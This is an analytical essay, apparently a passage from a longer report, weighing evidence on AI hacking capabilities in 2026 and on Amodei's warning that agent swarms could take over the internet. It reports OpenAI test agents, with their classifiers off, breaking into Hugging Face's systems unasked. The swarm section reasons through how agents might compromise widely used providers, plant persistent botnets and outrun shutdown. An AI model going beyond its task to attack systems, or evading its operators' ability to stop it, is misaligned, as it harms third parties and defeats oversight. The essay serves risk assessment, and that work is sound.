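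AISI's longest tasks were too easy to settle the question. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not use them to measure how far the model's ability exceeded that level.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which involved exploiting flaws, into a single index. Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026 with a score that the trend since early 2025 would have reached in about November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

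This is good evidence that the change was fast and that an ordinary forecast would have missed it, but not that there was a discontinuity, because the index tracks release dates rather than scale. The interval is also wide. If the true figure were 3 months, Mythos Preview would have been no more surprising than GPT-5.5, while at 13 months there would have been over a year less time to prepare.

### Was the ability new?

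Soon after the announcement, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, disputed the belief held by many frightened readers that the model had unexpectedly gained a new skill. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he recalled that in 2024 researchers had got GPT-4 to exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it. Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 serious flaws that nobody knew about, some of them decades old, and Anthropic made much the same claim for Mythos Preview, with "thousands" in place of 500. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on one well-known security test, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress.

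Newport was right that earlier models had some of this ability, and anyone who had followed their progress had reason to expect a stronger model. But his examples do not show that the progress was smooth. In the study of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, the previous model, exploited almost none of the flaws, so his evidence for continuity includes a jump at least as abrupt as the one he doubted. The 16.5-point gain is also hard to interpret, because a model that already scores 66.6% cannot improve tenfold on a test capped at 100%. Mythos Preview failed about half as often as that earlier model. Newport wrote before ExploitBench and ExploitGym existed, and his advice to disregard companies' claims until outsiders had checked them was sensible at the time.

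AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, made the most widely quoted objection. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, described giving the flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models that anyone can download, which "recovered much of the same analysis". According to Newport, all eight of the models that Fort tried on one flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, recognised it. (Newport also cited a similar finding by the head of the AI company Hugging Face, but one of his readers pointed out that this was AISLE's experiment again.)

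Fort's models had an easier task than Mythos Preview, which had started from whole programs. AISLE showed them the faulty piece of code, often with hints about what to look for, as its own article acknowledged and the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* emphasised. The difference matters because a model that recognises every flaw may also report flaws in sound code. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the small models had raised 12 false alarms in 18 cases. In a program with 10,000 pieces of code, ten of them faulty, that rate would produce 6,660 false alarms.

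Fort replied to the essay's author that critics were confusing these small experiments with AISLE's product. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reported that the product had found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it. This is much better evidence than the experiments, because the product had to find the flaws in a full operating system that Mythos Preview had already examined. It supports Fort's view that the software built around a model matters as well as the model. The result does not cover building exploits, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* noted that AISLE's report left open whether Mythos Preview was better at that.

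### One flaw in curl

The least flattering result came from curl, a free data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations on devices such as phones, cars and televisions. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the report he received after someone ran Mythos Preview on the code for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

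Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model found flaws better than earlier tools. He thought the earlier AI tools were significantly better than traditional ones, though. They had led to between 200 and 300 corrections in curl over the previous eight to ten months, which removed many of the easier flaws before Mythos Preview was used. The new report described about twenty other bugs, and Stenberg praised it for having barely any false positives among them.

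Later discoveries make it doubtful that Mythos Preview found so little because there was little left to find. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an October release that would fix 22 more, including one of high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. By November his team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Unless most of the later ones entered the code after May, Mythos Preview's scan had missed them. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November a scanning service run by Anthropic reported another 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted five, all of low severity. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one, but its case does not support the idea that Mythos Preview could find what nobody else could.

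### Epoch AI's two verdicts

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement at exploiting flaws, and much better at it than GPT-5.5, but could not tell how large the advance was at finding them.

Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that they were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But people were also searching far more than before, because Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches of the OpenBSD operating system, which found several dozen problems. At that price, $100 million would pay for 5,000 efforts of that size. An older model with the same budget might also have produced a large increase.

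To separate the model's effect from that of the money spent, someone would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same code. Epoch AI knew of no public test for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough for this comparison. The partners' reports help only a little, because Anthropic had given the partners free access. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said the model had not found new kinds of flaw.

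Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These may matter more in practice than finding a 27-year-old bug, since people still have to read the reports. Overall, it rejected the word "hype". It expected that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

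### The American response

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released a stronger model called Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

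Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Companies had little reason to see the framework as voluntary after the government had shown it could take a model off the market. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how the framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

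Officials had clearly stopped dismissing such warnings as publicity. But outsiders cannot see what test the models failed, or what changed in the 19 days before Anthropic restored them, so the officials' actions are not further evidence that the danger was real. Early access also has a weakness. The first checkpoint AISI tested was noticeably weaker than the one it received later. If a developer keeps improving a model after giving officials a copy 30 days before release, the officials may approve a less capable model than the public gets.

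### A harder network, December 2026

After April, AISI built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every attempt.

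GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

Other tests of the same models show a smaller change than the jump from never to always. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks that the models had to carry out from start to finish. The average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Mythos Preview had scored 29% on the same test, according to Epoch AI. On a separate set of challenges using real software and hardware, the success rate on the hard ones rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the most difficult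 category.

Meanwhile, the older tests were becoming less useful. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze on OpenAI's figures, reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview had fully succeeded on about half the flaws in that test in May. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, GPT-6 Astra scored 39%.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

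## The warnings of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. An agent is a language model that carries out a long task by itself using software tools, and a swarm is many agents working together. The warning went far beyond anything testers had measured. Even in December, AISI's hardest test was a single simulated company network that nobody was defending.

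### A week of warnings

Two former Anthropic researchers spoke out in the days before Amodei's essay, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). One of them, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post saying the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

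Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, for making it reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

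Amodei had complained before about slow governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared them to Treebeard, the ponderous talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that two hobbits can hardly rouse in time to save his forest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked AI companies to slow down as well, and proposed three steps:

- Each leading developer gives independent evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
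- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Franzen (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that this commitment did not pause the company's development of models or slow its training runs.

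Within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk also backed the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, but Altman and Amodei had not. Amodei still thought that slowing down in 2023 would have "made little sense", because models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Amodei, who had spent the years since building more powerful models.

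### The evidence for the forecast

Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited an incident in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test worked together to break into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to.

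He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thought a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe, and he expected swarms to become that capable soon. He worded the forecast cautiously, as a "worry" that such a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge, and a persistent one survives attempts to remove it.

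The July incident is better evidence than most earlier warnings had. People had observed agents attacking a target nobody had given them, and other companies, including Anthropic, had reported similar, less serious cases. But the incident mainly supports the claim that agents may attack things unasked. How much damage a later swarm could do depends on how fast its abilities grow.

In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 2.4 times as long in six months and about six times as long in a year. If recursive self-improvement, Amodei's first reason, halved the doubling time, they would become about 34 times as long in a year, so the forecast is very sensitive to it. Even with the right growth rate, nobody has a formula for working out what length of task corresponds to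 taking over the internet.

The warning is about how quickly capabilities improve in calendar time, and it does not depend on a sudden jump as models scale. The dispute over metrics therefore has little bearing on it. Even if agents' skill improved smoothly, they could overwhelm defenders who had only eight months to prepare.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Security specialists quickly disputed the idea that AI agents could take over the entire internet. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected several of their replies. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, said a takeover would be nearly impossible and expensive, even for AI agents, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies.

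Variety protects well against a program that spreads by exploiting one flaw, since a flaw in one kind of router is usually absent from another. It protects less well against agents that can look for a new flaw in each system they reach. Some software, such as curl, is also used nearly everywhere. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect, and that swarms could already cause "many billions in damage".

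Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed to the cost of computation. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs on other people's machines, whereas an AI swarm needs models and the computers to run them. The provider of a commercial model can notice attackers and cut them off, while attackers who download an open model have to pay for the computation themselves. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

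Cost may not be much of an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network at a median cost of $168. A million break-ins at that price would cost $168 million, which is a lot for a criminal gang but less than a thousandth of the damage Amodei had in mind. Real networks have defenders, so breaking into them would probably cost more. But agents would need an expensive model mainly for breaking in. Once inside, they could install ordinary botnet software, which runs cheaply on the hijacked machines.

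The limit Lee describes also works differently in Amodei's scenario, where the swarm may belong to an AI company that is already paying for the computation. That company could shut its agents down, but only if it noticed what they were doing before they installed something that would keep running without them. Lee's point is therefore a good argument for monitoring the agents that developers run internally, and evaluators with employee-like access could check whether developers do this.

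Dhamani also asked what "take over" means in practice. Controlling every connected device is close to impossible, but disabling a few services that most businesses rely on would be far easier and might cause enormous damage. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, said that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", and that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause serious disruption. He and Madduluri were defending a weaker claim than Amodei's, but it is more plausible and matters more to a hospital or a bank.

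Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they do not have to show how the concept could become reality. This is the hardest objection to answer, since Amodei gave few specifics about how the takeover would happen. Bill Joy's 2000 essay had a similar gap between a molecular circuit and a self-copying assembler. This lack of support is a good reason to give Amodei's forecast less weight, but it does not show that a takeover is impossible.

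Sabin also noted that before the July test, OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous activity. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what customers could do with the company's products. It is more relevant to Amodei's scenario, because developers run powerful agents without such filters to find out what the agents can do.

### The president and the chipmaker

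On 14 September, President Trump posted that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He later suggested that the people calling for guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

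Trump also said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In June it had forced the company to withdraw two models for 19 days. His claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI could do nothing very dangerous. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House later took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The White House's "Accord on Super Intelligence" also recommended measures similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. The government's actions were thus closer to Amodei's position than the president's posts were.

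Trump made a more substantial argument when he claimed that constraining AI could let China overtake the United States, and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. This is a serious objection to slowing down if China would not slow down too, but it has no bearing on whether a swarm could take over the internet. A person could accept Amodei's forecast in full and still think that an American slowdown would make things worse.

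During a podcast interview that day, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump, and the two agreed that alarm about AI was excessive. Huang had already described the risks as overblown. He may be right about the general level of alarm, and several of the security specialists would probably agree with him about this forecast, but they gave reasons that others can check. He also had an obvious interest, because a slower expansion of AI could reduce demand for advanced chips. Share prices slipped that Monday for the same reason.

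### Who had something to gain?

The 2023 charge that AI companies spread fear for profit returned, this time in connection with plans to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a public offering in June. Nolan reported that its shares might start trading in mid-October at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was preparing its own listing. Investors can also take a warning that AI may soon be able to take over the internet as a sign that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and sceptics had long suspected that such warnings were meant to have this effect.

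Coxon wrote that his own post was "not a marketing stunt", and his finances partly support that claim. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, but it is unclear whether his post would make them more or less valuable, since talk of superhuman AI might raise their value while a pause would probably lower it.

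Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. He was therefore reporting the beliefs of people inside the companies and the pressures on them, not specific wrongdoing at Anthropic. Together with Hubinger's and Marks's posts, his account is fairly good evidence that many of the people giving warnings are sincere. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, because colleagues who talk mostly to one another can share a mistaken belief.

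Amodei's interests are harder to separate from his argument. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leading companies, including Anthropic, stay in front. Trump said regulation would destroy these companies, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Critics in 2023 had said the opposite, that regulation would protect the big companies. Which view is right depends on the rules, and neither helps to establish what a swarm can do.

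If a retired engineer with no shares in any company had written Amodei's essay, Dhamani's point about the variety of networks, Lee's about computation and Notch's about the missing steps would still apply. So would John Mueller's argument, published six days after the essay, that confident predictions of catastrophe have a poor record. The suspicion that the author wanted to raise a company's valuation would not apply, nor would Trump's talk of a conspiracy, though his concern about China would still be an argument about policy.

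Motives matter to readers who cannot check the evidence, because people with something to sell have a reason to select and exaggerate it. Amodei's word alone should count for little with those readers. But the July incident happened at a rival company, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it, so the evidence for it does not depend on his word.

### Warning and building at the same time

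Other critics thought Anthropic was not acting as though it believed its own warnings. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction that Amodei signed in 2023, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reported the statement's central complaint, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

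The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to its newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026). People with such different views could sign because the complaint is about consistency, so they could accuse Anthropic of recklessness if they thought the danger was real, or of pretending if they thought it was imaginary.

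Amodei's second essay, published at the end of November, comes closest to an answer from Anthropic. He argued that a company can push its rivals to adopt safe practices by showing that they are possible, and that this works better if the company leads the field. He admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

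Amodei also proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the industry as a whole. He said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserted rather than argued that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

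Amodei's explanation is coherent. A company can sincerely fear a race and keep competing in it, because stopping alone would give the lead to a rival it trusts less. Coxon and Marks both described Anthropic's position roughly this way, although Coxon thought it was no excuse. But the explanation fits almost anything Anthropic might do. Anthropic could describe releasing a stronger model as staying ahead to influence the others, and holding one back as being careful. Evidence of sincerity would have to involve a sacrifice, such as a long delay in releasing a finished model, if outside evaluators could confirm that the delay was for safety reasons. Amodei wrote that the company had given up revenue or parts of its lead many times.

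Even proven hypocrisy would not make the forecast less likely to come true. If Anthropic is building dangerous systems while warning about them, the danger is somewhat greater than if it had stopped building them.

### What governments had done by December

Politicians had a large audience to respond to. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Both authors write for the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the subject, but the size of Coxon's audience alone makes the surge believable. It doesn't show that people agreed with him, since many who saw his post may have thought it absurd.

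Senator Bernie Sanders responded most directly. The day after Coxon's post spread, he said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill that month. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) describes it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the other three proposals in the table. None of the four had become law by early December.

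| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Create a regulator that could block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
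| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for models' unintended actions against others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The last three proposals would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, with its inside evaluators and limits on the speed of progress, comes closest to Amodei's plan. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, long after Amodei's deadline. The bill therefore responds to his general concern about self-improving AI but could do little about the specific danger he described.

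On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

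A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That order makes some sense for a danger that crosses borders, since a British law could not stop a swarm that escaped from a company in California. It also means Britain will probably have no binding rules of its own for some time.

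### What would count by September 2027

Amodei's forecast covers the period from 12 March to 12 September 2027. He predicted only that a swarm could be capable of a takeover, so he could be right even if the internet works normally throughout.

A working internet in September 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against him, and not enough reason to mock the forecast. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that such a swarm will be possible by that date and, if it is, a 10% chance that one will get loose and take down the internet by then. If nothing happens, that person should lower the 50% only to about 47%.

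Tests could provide much better evidence. The forecast would look considerably stronger if large groups of agents with their safeguards off could spread without human help through many simulated networks of different designs and keep control while human defenders tried to remove them. AISI's December result covers only a small part of this, since it involved one network and no defenders. A low cost per computer would also strengthen the forecast, because Lee's objection depends on that cost being high. If the best models of mid-2027 repeatedly failed such tests, or defenders removed them within hours, Amodei would have been wrong at least about the timing.

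Real attacks could also confirm Amodei's forecast. The clearest confirmation would be a botnet that was built mainly by AI agents, controlled computers at thousands of unrelated organisations in many countries, survived weeks of attempts to remove it and caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that brought down one software provider and cost $10 billion would support Madduluri and Nelson, who said that serious damage was possible without a full takeover. It should not count as confirmation of Amodei's forecast unless he says beforehand that this is what he meant by taking over the internet.

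If what Anthropic warned about does not happen, the company may also say that its warning helped prevent it. As with acid rain and the ozone layer, that claim would need evidence. Embedded evaluators could supply some of it, because they could see what a developer's agents were able to do before the company restrained them.
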